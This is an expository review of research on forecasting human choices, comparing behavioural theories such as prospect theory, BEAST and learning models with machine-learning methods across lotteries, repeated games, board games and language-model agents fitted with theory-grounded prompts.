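Andrews and colleagues collected 44 samples of certainty equivalents from 14 papers. One paper, by l'Haridon and Vieider, supplied 30 of the samples, each from a different country. Each sample contains between 72 and 8,906 observations.

They tested two theories. Expected utility has one parameter, as in the example. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four, two of which describe how people value gains and losses. The other two, δ and γ, describe how people distort probabilities:

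w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

For instance, if δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, people treat a 10% chance as if it were 25%.

The black-box algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a kernel regression, which relies most on the training lotteries closest to the new one. Both used default settings. Tuning them by cross-validation within the training domain made them transfer worse.

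The next table compares the models within and across domains. The column for new data from the same domain gives each model's average error relative to the random forest's. The other columns give 86% forecast intervals for a model fitted in one randomly chosen domain and tested in another.

| Model | Error in the same domain | Raw transfer error ($) | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
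|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory, γ only | 1.12 | 2.50–15.83 | 1.03–2.54 | 1.00–1.47 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.06 | 2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75–33.62 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

Within a domain, each algorithm beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 cases, though not by much. Across domains, the upper ends of the algorithms' intervals are about twice as high in dollars as those of the theories. Expected utility was the least accurate model within domains, so a researcher choosing a model by cross-validation within one domain would have ranked it last. But it has the lowest upper bound for both shortfall and deterioration.

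The intervals overlap because some transfers are easy for every model. The random forest had a lower error than four-parameter prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of domains. But it was rarely much better, and in the worst pair its error was 32.8 times the theory's. For a forecaster, the theory's main advantage is that it makes very large errors less likely.

This advantage also holds when the new domain comes from a different source. At every quantile from the median upwards, four-parameter prospect theory had a lower worst-case bound than the random forest, whatever the value of Γ. A stricter test gives both models the same weights, chosen to favour the forest. Prospect theory still had the lower bound from about the 95th percentile upwards for raw error, and from about the 87th upwards for shortfall.

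The analysis relies heavily on one paper, which is a weakness. Thirty countries from the same study are hardly a random selection of domains, and 870 of the 1,892 ordered pairs consist of two of those countries, where the lotteries were nearly identical. Andrews and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one domain, and the algorithms again transferred worse.

### New people and new lotteries

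Overfitting to peculiarities of one group of people probably isn't the main reason the algorithms did worse. If it were, they should also have done worse when Andrews and colleagues fitted the models in one country and tested them in another, using the data from the 30 countries. People in 29 of the countries valued the same 28 lotteries, and people in the remaining one valued 24 of those. The models' intervals for raw transfer error were almost indistinguishable, and none of the shortfall intervals went much above 1.25.

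They then regrouped the same data so that each of the 24 lotteries common to all the countries was a domain, with answers from every country combined. A model had to learn from one lottery and predict the value of another. The theories did much better than the algorithms, by an even larger margin than in the main analysis. Prospect theory with γ as its only parameter had the lowest upper bounds.

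Training on a single lottery is an extreme test because an algorithm can't learn from it how prizes affect value. With three or five training lotteries, the intervals became narrower for every model, but the theories still did better than the algorithms. In the main analysis, training on three subject pools instead of one also narrowed the random forest's interval considerably and reduced its disadvantage.

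The two tests give different results because of how the models make predictions. An algorithm can reuse the average answer for each lottery when a new group values familiar ones, but it has to extrapolate when the lotteries are new. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value outside their range. The kernel regression's predictions shrink towards zero for lotteries far from all those in its training data. The theories instead use a formula that connects the value of one lottery to the value of any other.

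Andrews and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from the lotteries alone, without using anyone's answers. Predicting the same ratio for every transfer gave a mean squared error of 2.57, and using information about the training and target lotteries reduced it to 0.76. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. The predicted ratio was 5.47 for transfers from the three domains where it did not vary and 1.43 for all other transfers, so the forest's disadvantage doesn't come only from those three unusual domains.

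Prospect theory transfers better here because the patterns it can fit extend sensibly to lotteries outside the training data. Its advantage doesn't come from being rigid, since the four-parameter version can approximate a large share of all possible valuation patterns for lotteries with two prizes.

The same distinction helps interpret the tests on games. Zhu and colleagues' follow-up games came from the same generator as their training games, so an algorithm without theory should do well on them. The lottery results suggest that it would have more trouble with payoffs or structures outside the training range. They can't show how well theories of play would predict behaviour in a new kind of game, because people may also change how they reason about each other. The next section describes a cross-domain test of learning models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Andrews and colleagues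 mention.

### A theory's prediction as an input

Andrews and colleagues left hybrid models for future work. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, present one for choices between two lotteries. Their model, BEAST-GB, gives a machine-learning algorithm the predictions of a behavioural theory called BEAST and other information about the problem. The algorithm is gradient boosting (GB), which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

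BEAST is short for "best estimate and sampling tools". It simulates thousands of people, and as *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets out, each of them chooses lottery A if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + noise > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a lottery's expected value. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines. Under the published parameter values, which *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists, each simulated person imagines between one and three outcomes. The theory has four ways of generating them: a person may draw outcomes with their stated probabilities, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only the worst one, or consider only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss.

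Suppose A pays 40 with probability 80% and otherwise nothing, while B pays 30 for certain. The expected values are 32 and 30, so the best estimates favour A by 2. A person who imagines one outcome with the stated probabilities thinks of 40 four times out of five. That is 10 more than B pays, so the total is 2 + 10 = 12 in favour of A, before noise. One time in five the person thinks of zero, and the total is 2 − 30 = −28. A person who considers only the worst outcome always gets −28. Averaging over many such people gives the predicted share who choose A.

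Prospect theory assumes that people believe the stated probabilities and then distort them. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* that in BEAST, people behave as if they doubt the description and use it to recall similar experiences. They then favour whatever worked best in those cases.

### The prediction competition

BEAST-GB won CPC18, an open competition to predict choices between lotteries. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe the competition in an earlier version of the paper, which doesn't yet use the name BEAST-GB. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems and had to predict the choices in 60 others. The organisers published the new problems and their results only after the deadline, so nobody could fit a model to them. People made repeated choices with feedback, and in some problems they weren't told the probabilities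 of one option.

The organisers scored the 20 submissions by mean squared error and converted each error into an equivalent number of observations. A score of 10 means a researcher would have to observe about 10 people making a choice before their average predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

| Submission | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting with BEAST | 1 | 23.7 |
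| Best theory without machine learning, based heavily on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only submission without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

In this competition, theory contributed most of the predictive accuracy. Machine learning improved predictions only as much as observing one more person would have, and the difference between the top two submissions was not statistically significant. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST alone. The submission without theory performed significantly worse than the winner.

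The winner also used features derived from BEAST's separate mechanisms. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either these features or BEAST's overall prediction, accuracy fell. All seven hybrid submissions used predictions from BEAST or a close variant, but this isn't independent support for BEAST because the organisers had published it as a baseline for entrants to build on.

In a later and more informative comparison, Plonsky and colleagues gave a random forest the predictions of five theories, one at a time, and tested it on 48 problems with known probabilities and no feedback. The next table gives the equivalent number of observations for each theory alone and as an input to the forest.

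| Theory | Alone | With a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory, with noise | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory, without noise | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The forest improved every theory, but it didn't make a weak theory as good as a strong one. BEAST had the advantage of being fitted to more data, although the extra problems were of a different kind. Prospect theory does poorly here, although it did well in Andrews and colleagues' study. People in that study had a different task, valuing one simple lottery at a time, and prospect theory was compared only with expected utility and two general-purpose algorithms. Their results show that a theory of risk can transfer better than an algorithm, but not that prospect theory is the theory that transfers best.

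Plonsky and colleagues also tested the procedure on two data sets from extensive-form games, in which players move one after another. They split an existing theory of play into its mechanisms and gave these, along with the theory's predictions, to a random forest. In both data sets, this hybrid predicted the test games better than the theory alone. In one, it beat every model submitted to the original competition. So the method isn't limited to lotteries, though these competitions test models on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

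### New experimental contexts

The 2025 article extends the tests to two large data sets, on which BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. BEAST-GB therefore remained useful when data were plentiful, whereas Zhu and colleagues' hybrids did not beat a network without theory. Those hybrids must follow the theory's formula, but BEAST-GB uses the theory only as an input, so its trees can depart from it where the data support doing so.

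BEAST-GB also predicted well in experimental contexts that were not in its training data. It did better there than direct empirical generalisation, which uses behaviour observed in one context to predict behaviour in another. This is a demanding comparison because real choices contain regularities that no theory includes. But those choices also reflect the context in which people made them, as in the different versions of the 11–20 game.

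Theory may lose its advantage when the presentation changes more radically. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examined choices between options described only in words, such as a promise of consistency without surprisingly high rewards. Machine-learning models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models that used BEAST for features or artificial training data. BEAST needs prizes and probabilities, which verbal descriptions don't supply.

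### A theory as a source of training data

A theory can also generate artificial choices to train an algorithm before it learns from people. The winners of CPC18 tried this in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They used BEAST to predict choices in a large number of artificial problems and trained a neural network to reproduce its predictions. They then fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on the competition's human data. Its mean squared error on the test problems was 0.0048, which was 0.0022 lower than the competition's theoretical baseline and also lower than the error of their own winning submission.

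In the earlier competition, CPC15, ordinary machine-learning algorithms given only the prizes and probabilities all did worse than BEAST, probably because they had too little data. Pretraining gives the network a reasonable starting point, so training on human data only has to correct the theory's mistakes.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, applied the same method to the prices of options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. They pretrained a network on prices from a theoretical model and fine-tuned it on market data. This network substantially outperformed both the theoretical model and networks trained only on data. The gains were especially large in small samples, in unstable markets, and when the theory was not too far wrong. The result for unstable markets fits the evidence from lotteries, because old data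 are least likely to resemble new cases when markets are unstable. However, option prices are very different from initial play in games.

Fine-tuning can fail if real data are very scarce. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) combines a theoretical model of the economy with only a few hundred quarterly observations. So few observations would hardly change a network that had been pretrained on a vast amount of artificial data. The researchers therefore mixed real and artificial data from the start, with 90% artificial data in their main version. The same problem could arise for games, where the older experiments cover only a few hundred games and a theory can generate choices for millions.

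A researcher who trusts only part of a theory can use that part alone. *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions* (2026) uses restrictions from theory instead of a complete model. One such restriction is that the right to buy a share at a set price can't be worth more when that price is higher. GameNet's treatment of relabelled actions is a similar restriction for games, and it holds whether or not people reason in levels.

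Artificial data can cover problems that no experiment has tested, which is where the algorithms in Andrews and colleagues' study had trouble. But for those problems the network depends almost entirely on the theory, and there are no human choices to correct the network's predictions if the theory is wrong.

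## Repeated games and unfamiliar board games

Most of the forecasts described so far concern a single choice. In a repeated game, people see the results of earlier rounds and respond to them, so a forecaster also needs a model of learning. In a board game, the value of a move depends on the moves that follow, so a forecaster has to know how far ahead people plan. Errors can also build up over a long game. For example, a model that predicts too much cooperation in the first round will also be wrong about what people learn from it.

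### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Researchers often rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator then earns 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l. In the repeated version, another round follows with probability δ (delta), so matches last five rounds on average when δ is 0.8. When a match ends, everyone starts a new one with a random partner.

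When δ is at least g/(1 + g), lasting cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria, so equilibrium theory makes no clear forecast for this game. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, tried to predict the average rate of cooperation in an experimental session without using any choices from that session. Their model needs only g, l, δ and the number and length of the matches. The lengths are random, but an experimenter can draw them before the session.

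The pooled data cover 161 laboratory sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 people and 232,298 choices. The sessions span 28 treatments, each a combination of g, l and δ. People cooperated 44% of the time overall.

Their model uses a measure of how risky it is to cooperate. Suppose half of all players always defect. The other half follow a strategy called Grim, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. A Grim player earns 1/(1 − δ) on average against another Grim player and loses l against a defector. A player who always defects earns 1 + g against Grim and nothing against another defector. The two strategies do equally well on average when δ equals (g + l)/(1 + g + l). The measure, ΔRD, is the difference between the actual δ and this value:

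ΔRD = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

The probability that a player cooperates in the first round of match s is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α + β·ΔRD + e(s)]))

where e(s) is the player's experience, which starts at zero and changes after every match:

e(s) = e(s − 1) + λ · a(s − 1) · V(s − 1)

Here a is +1 if the player opened the previous match by cooperating and −1 if they opened by defecting, and V is their total payoff from that match. A profitable match therefore makes a player more likely to open the same way again. In this model, λ is the speed of learning, not the precision parameter of earlier sections.

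After the first round, a player's probability of cooperating depends only on the previous round's outcome, and this rule is the same for all players and treatments. The estimated probabilities are 99.5% after mutual cooperation, 35.5% after a round in which only one player cooperated, and 1.2% after mutual defection.

This is a drastic simplification, but the data support it fairly well. In the online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder show that the outcome of the first round explains 58% of the variation in how much a person cooperates in the rest of the match. Adding the treatment's parameters raises that share by less than one percentage point.

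### From a first choice to a path

The other estimates are −0.268 for α, 1.291 for β and 0.182 for λ. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder work through a game in which g and l are both 2 and δ is 0.8, so ΔRD is zero. In the first match, 43.3% of players open with cooperation. A player whose first match is five rounds of mutual cooperation earns 5, and their probability of opening with cooperation rises to 65.6%. A player who defects against a cooperator and then has four rounds of mutual defection earns 3, and their probability falls to 30.6%.

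How the whole group's behaviour changes over time depends on which opening move earns more. The next table applies the estimates to three invented games, assuming a very large population, matches of exactly the average length, and the average payoff for each first-round outcome.

| g and l | δ | ΔRD | First-match payoff after cooperating first | First-match payoff after defecting first | Open with cooperation, match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
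|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 53% | 56% | 60% |

In the first game, cooperators lose money on average and defectors gain, so cooperation declines. In the second, opening with cooperation earns nearly the same as opening with defection, and the level of cooperation changes little. In the third, opening with cooperation earns about twice as much as opening with defection, and cooperation grows.

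In the experiments too, first-round cooperation rises over a session when ΔRD is above 0.15, falls when ΔRD is below zero and stays roughly level in between. The game's parameters have little direct effect on the first choice. According to the fitted model, learning causes about 88% of the differences in first-round cooperation between treatments by the last match.

### New sessions and new treatments

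Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared their model with a regression on ΔRD alone and with several machine-learning methods. Each method predicted average cooperation in three tests. In the easiest test, the held-out sessions could use the same treatments as the training sessions. In the hardest test, they divided the treatments into five groups, mainly by ΔRD, and predicted each group from the other four. For instance, a model trained only on games where cooperation can be an equilibrium might have to predict play in games where it can't. In the third test, they fitted the models to the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. The table gives mean squared errors.

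| Method | New sessions | New group of treatments | Second halves of new sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 0.0517 | 0.0885 | 0.0695 |
| Regression on ΔRD | 0.0189 | 0.0255 | 0.0281 |
| LASSO regression | 0.0143 | 0.0267 | 0.0284 |
| Support vector regression | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 0.0282 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.0147 | 0.0454 | 0.0254 |
| Learning model | 0.0138 | 0.0177 | 0.0220 |

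The learning model and the machine-learning methods are statistically indistinguishable with familiar treatments. With new treatments, the typical error of the boosted trees rises from 12 to 21 percentage points, while that of the learning model rises only from 12 to 13. The learning model is significantly better than every other method in this test except support vector regression, where the difference narrowly misses significance.

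This matches Andrews and colleagues' result for lotteries, but the test on new treatments is a little easier than it looks. The researchers assumed constant behaviour after the first round because they had seen it in the full data set, including the treatments they later held out. Many of the 17 papers also tested several treatments, so the training data probably often came from the same laboratories as the test data. Every game was also a prisoner's dilemma in which players could see exactly what their partner had done.

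An earlier paper, *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016), also models the first move separately from later ones. One part of its model predicts the first move from the game's structure alone, and the other predicts later moves from the structure and the history of play. The model also successfully predicted behaviour in experimental designs it had not been calibrated on.

In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's study, the accuracy on new treatments comes mostly from the theory, since the researchers estimated only six parameters from the data. Adding machine learning improved the forecasts by at most a trivial amount. The researchers tried using the learning model's predictions as an input to the algorithms, much as BEAST-GB does with a theory of choice between lotteries, and letting an algorithm predict play after the first round. Versions of the model with more parameters also did no better,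 apart from a very slight and insignificant gain from allowing two types of player.

Even a correct model could not predict every session closely. The researchers simulated groups of 14 people playing 10,000 matches of a treatment with a ΔRD of 0.11. The middle 90% of the groups ended with cooperation rates from 0% to 79%, although all the simulated players followed the same rule. In a small group, a few lucky or unlucky early matches can push everyone towards cooperation or defection. With a ΔRD of −0.32, the middle 90% ranged only from 0% to 4%.

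### Predicting the next move

The ranking reverses if the task is to predict a person's next choice from everything they have done so far. Predicting that each person would repeat their last choice was right 84.6% of the time. The learning model was right 87.6% of the time, or 88.3% with three types of player, and boosted trees were right 90.9% of the time. Boosted trees had far more data to learn from in this test, because every choice counts as an observation, whereas the other tests had only one observation per session. They also didn't have to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar treatment, because Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder held out people but not treatments.

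Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, had already predicted individual moves in games absent from the training data. They used data from an experiment by Selten and Chmura with 12 two-by-two games, each with only a mixed equilibrium. In each of 108 sessions, four row players and four column players played one game for 200 rounds. Kolumbus and Noti trained neural networks on 11 of the games and predicted every move in the twelfth, leaving out each game in turn.

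The networks received both players' actions in the previous 20 rounds and nothing about the payoffs. The best network predicted 79.5% of moves correctly. It did better than Nash equilibrium, four behavioural versions of equilibrium, a reinforcement learning model and a model in which players respond to how often their opponent has chosen each action. A player who best responded to the network's predictions would have earned 87.5% of the highest possible payoff, compared with 78.3% for a player who knew only how often people chose each action in that game.

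Payoff information improved the predictions when the networks saw only a few past rounds. Once they saw more than 11 rounds, the networks without payoffs did better. Networks trained on other sessions of the same game did worse than those trained on the other 11 games, probably because they had much less data.

These results show that some habits carry over between games, but the habits may be simple. Predicting that a player would repeat their last action did about as well as the weakest network, which was right 74.5% of the time. The networks also need 20 rounds of play in the new game before they can predict anything, so they solve a different problem from Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's session forecasts, which are available before anyone has played. In the Selten and Chmura games, recent moves already reflect how people respond to the payoffs, so a network can predict later moves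 without being given the payoffs. This doesn't help with predicting initial play, when there are no earlier moves to use.

### Programs that describe how people play

Neural networks like these are hard to interpret. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a search procedure to produce readable models instead. The game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Seven of the opponents followed fixed patterns, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and exploited them. The human data, from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, contain 129,087 choices by 411 people. Wang and colleagues collected 90,000 choices from each of four language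 models under similar conditions.

The search system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, began with a short program that picks each move with equal probability. A language model proposed changes to the code. The system then fitted each new program's parameters (up to ten) to the training data and scored the program on accuracy and simplicity. Good programs became the starting points for further changes.

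On the human data, the best program predicted choices significantly better than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, an established learning model that combines reinforcement with beliefs about what the opponent will do. The program did about as well as a recurrent neural network, a black-box algorithm designed for sequences. AlphaEvolve's programs predicted the choices of three of the four language models better than the neural network did.

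To compare people with language models, Wang and colleagues took the simplest program for each that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The human program works roughly as follows after each round:

1. It compares the result with the value it had stored for that move in that situation.
2. It adjusts the stored value, at one speed for good surprises and another for bad ones, and lets the other values fade.
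3. It updates a running count of how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors.
4. It favours moves that should do well against that opponent, with an extra bias towards repeating its own last move.

The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also learn values and model the opponent, but they track which move the opponent tends to play after each of its own moves. The program for GPT 5.1 tracks what follows each pair of moves. These three language models won more often than people did, mainly because they found the opponents' patterns sooner. People who kept playing eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed patterns. The program for the fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, keeps a simple count of the opponent's moves, like the human program, and the model's win rate fell as the game went on.

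The difference in opponent models plausibly explains the win rates, though the programs needn't describe how anyone actually thinks. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that predict well. The search also drew on theory, since the language model that wrote the code was instructed to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and had presumably been trained on the published learning models.

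Wang and colleagues tested their programs on unseen people but not on unseen games. They searched for programs using half the sessions, then refitted the parameters on part of the other half and predicted the rest. All of these sessions used the same rock-paper-scissors rules and set of opponents. They changed the game only in one check, which multiplied the payoffs by ten for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The program's score fell from 0.491 to 0.462, where random guessing scores 0.333. Nobody has yet shown that the human program predicts play in a different repeated game.

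### Board games nobody has practised

People playing a game for the first time have no earlier rounds to learn from. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 121 two-player board games in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. The games are all variants of tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid and usually try to make a row of a certain length. The variants change the size of the board, allow only diagonal rows, give one player an extra piece at the start, or make the first player to complete a row lose.

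The model, which they call the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It gives each empty square a value:

V = 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂) + 2^(1−ξ)

Here n₁ is the length of the longest row the piece would form, counting only rows that could still win, plus one if the move wins immediately. The second term rewards blocking, where n₂ is the length of the row the opponent could have made on that square, minus 0.5 unless the opponent would have won. The last term favours the centre, since ξ runs from 0 in the middle of the board to 1 at the edge.

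In a game where four in a row wins, making a row of three adds 2³ = 8 points, and stopping the opponent from making one adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Completing the row of four adds 2⁵ = 32. The model then chooses a square using the logit formula with a precision of 1, so a move worth 2.3 points more than another is ten times as likely to be chosen.

The model judges a game before playing it by simulating a few matches, playing both sides, and averaging the results. Collins and colleagues asked 238 people how likely each game was to end in a draw, and how likely the first player was to win if it didn't. They had at least a minute per game and could try out moves on a blank board. From their answers, the researchers calculated the first player's expected payoff, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The next table shows how much of the variation in these judgements different models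 explain.

| Model | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.47 |
| Intuitive Gamer that always picks the best-scoring move | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a strong game-playing algorithm | 0.60 |
| "Expert" version that searches about five moves ahead | 0.65 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 |
| Agreement between two halves of the participants | 0.82 |

The Intuitive Gamer therefore predicts people's average judgements about as well as the noise in the data allows. The stronger algorithms predict them less well because they evaluate the games more accurately than people do. A separate group of 246 people rated how much fun each game would be. A regression on three features of the imagined matches (balance, length and the advantage of thinking over moving at random) explained 57% of the variation in those ratings, close to the limit of about 60%.

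Collins and colleagues then had 302 people play 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe against each other, one match per game. The Intuitive Gamer model explained 72% of the variation in results between games, about as much as the other participants' advance judgements did. On a geometric average across 9,892 moves, it gave the chosen move about 1.7 times as much probability as the expert version did and twice as much as random choice. In a mixture of the three models fitted to each game separately, the Intuitive Gamer had the largest share in 37 of the 41 games.

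Theory accounts for nearly all of this accuracy. The researchers set all three weights to 1 and chose the powers of two before they collected any human play. The human judgements helped set only the number of imagined matches (six). The model therefore makes real forecasts for each game, without the fitted parameters that most models in earlier sections need. But Collins and colleagues drew its rules from earlier studies of similar games and from their own experience of playing them, so the games were less new to them than to the participants.

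The model predicts worst in unusual or familiar games, such as several where completing a row loses, and tic-tac-toe, which people already know. Near the end of a match, when fewer moves remain, versions that search deeper predict about as well as the model does. Its scoring rule also depends on counting pieces in a row, so the model would need new rules to predict how beginners play chess or Go, or how people play cooperative games.

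## Language-model agents instructed with a theory and fitted to human data

Most of the models described so far need payoffs in a fixed format, but a language model can take the rules of any game in ordinary words. Manning and Horton (2025, revised March 2026) use this flexibility to predict play in games nobody has tested. They instruct a language model to decide the way a behavioural theory says people do, fit the instructions to human choices in one game, and check them in a related game before making predictions.

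### Two ways to fit a prompt

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. A theory-grounded prompt puts a theory into words, as "You are self-interested but fair" does for the dictator game. The method has four steps:

1. Find human data from at least two settings that the theory should explain and that resemble the new one.
2. Write candidate prompts that express the theory.
3. Fit the prompts to one data set, and rewrite them if the fit is poor.
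4. Run the fitted agents in the other setting, and check that they predict people better than a baseline agent, which receives only the rules.

Manning and Horton offer two ways to do the fitting. The selection method starts from a fixed list of prompts. Running the language model many times with prompt θ gives a distribution of choices, P̂_θ. If P is the human distribution and d a measure of distance between distributions, the method finds the weights w that solve

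minimise d(P, Σ w_θ · P̂_θ), with every w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1

The weights are shares of a simulated population. For example, if a quarter of people requested 19 and the rest requested 17, a prompt that always produced 19 would get a weight of 0.25 and one that always produced 17 would get 0.75. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) uses a related method in which the weights change with the question. Manning and Horton keep the weights the same in every game, so predicted play can change only if the language model responds differently to the new rules.

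The construction method uses one prompt with numbers in it, such as a weight φ₁ on the player's own payoff and a dislike φ₂ of earning less than others. It finds the numbers that solve

minimise d(P, P̂_θ(φ)) over φ = (φ₁, φ₂, …)

There is no formula for how the language model's choices depend on these numbers, so Manning and Horton search for values by trial. They use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next values to try based on the results so far.

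### Checking the fit in a different game

The reason for the fourth step comes from machine learning. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green fields and most photographs of camels show deserts, so the program can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Mixing all the photographs together hides the problem. If they are instead separated by country, and 80% of the cows stand in green fields in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. A method that uses only stable links will therefore ignore the background.

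Arjovsky and colleagues call each source of data an environment, e. If R_e is the prediction error there, the method looks for a description of the data, Φ, and a rule, w, that solve

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w is also the best rule for Φ in each environment separately

In their example, a quantity X₁ influences Y, which in turn influences X₂. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best forecast of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1 in both environments, while the best forecast from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. An ordinary regression on both would rely almost entirely on X₂, because X₂ follows Y closely in these data, and its forecasts would be badly wrong wherever something other than Y changed X₂.

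Manning and Horton treat games as environments, as in invariant risk minimization. A prompt to pick a number between 6 and 9 fits the 20-dollar dictator game but fails in the 5-dollar one, much as an image classifier that relies on a green background to recognise cows fails when the background changes. But they borrow only the principle of the method, since they check whether weights fitted to one game beat the baseline agent in another, not whether the same weights would also be the best ones there. Even the full method offers no general guarantee. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that it can miss the rule that holds across environments, even with infinitely many environments to learn from. Manning and Horton also say that no procedure can guarantee good predictions in an arbitrary new setting without a correct causal model.

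### Ten prompts for the 11–20 game

The main application fits the agents to the choices Arad and Rubinstein's students made in the basic 11–20 game, and validates them on the students' choices in the costless and cycle versions. The language model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It runs at a temperature of 1, which leaves its answers fairly variable.

Manning and Horton ran the baseline agent 1,000 times on the basic game, and it requested 19 in 87% of the runs. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) had already found that other language models also tended to request 19.

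Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts, most of which name one or more levels of reasoning. In each, they first tell the model that it is a human being with the usual biases. In all but the prompt about random choice, they also explain that a k-level thinker thinks k steps ahead and that a 0-level thinker takes the largest guaranteed amount. The agent first reasons about how others might respond, then sees that reasoning again and chooses a number. They ran each prompt 100 times and mixed the prompts using the weights that brought the cumulative distribution of choices closest to the students'.

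| Instruction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Be a level-0 thinker and take the most guaranteed money | 0.065 |
| Vary between levels 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Vary between levels 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Vary between levels 0, 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Vary between levels 0 and 3 | 0 |
| Vary between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 0.469 |
| Vary between levels 0 and 4 | 0.013 |
| Vary between levels 0 and 5 | 0.339 |
| Pick randomly among lower numbers as the best way to win | 0.114 |
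| Be *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory | 0 |

The KL divergence from the students' choices in the basic game fell from 2.7 for the baseline agent to 0.3 for the weighted mixture. With the same weights, the divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless version and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version, so the mixture passed validation in both.

The weights are weaker evidence of how the students reasoned than they seem. Manning and Horton note that the weights are consistent with Arad and Rubinstein's finding that most students reasoned for up to three steps or chose at random. But several prompts overlap. Instructions to vary between levels 0 and 4 and between levels 0 and 5 are nearly the same, so a small change in the simulated choices could move much of the weight from one to the other. The level-k model also assigns each player a single level, whereas an agent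 given one of these prompts is told to vary its level.

### Prompts with no theory

To test whether the theory matters, Manning and Horton fitted three other sets of prompts to the basic game in the same way. One names 20 historical figures, another names the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and the third has ten prompts that each tell the agent to always pick a particular number from 11 to 20.

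Julius Caesar received a weight of 0.891 and Confucius the remaining 0.109. Among the personality types, ENFP (extraverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving) received all the weight. Neither mixture fitted even the basic game, with divergences of 2.16 and 2.36. These prompts hardly change how the language model plays. Nearly all the agents request 19, so no weighting of them can reproduce a group that mostly requests 17 and 18.

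The "always pick" prompts have the opposite problem. Their weights copy the students' choice frequencies, so they fit the basic game perfectly and would have fitted any other set of choices equally well. But they make the same prediction whatever the rules are, so their error in a new version is roughly the divergence between the students who played that version and those who played the basic game. This divergence is 1.26 for the costless version, which is worse than the baseline agent's error, and 1.00 for the cycle version, which is only slightly worse.

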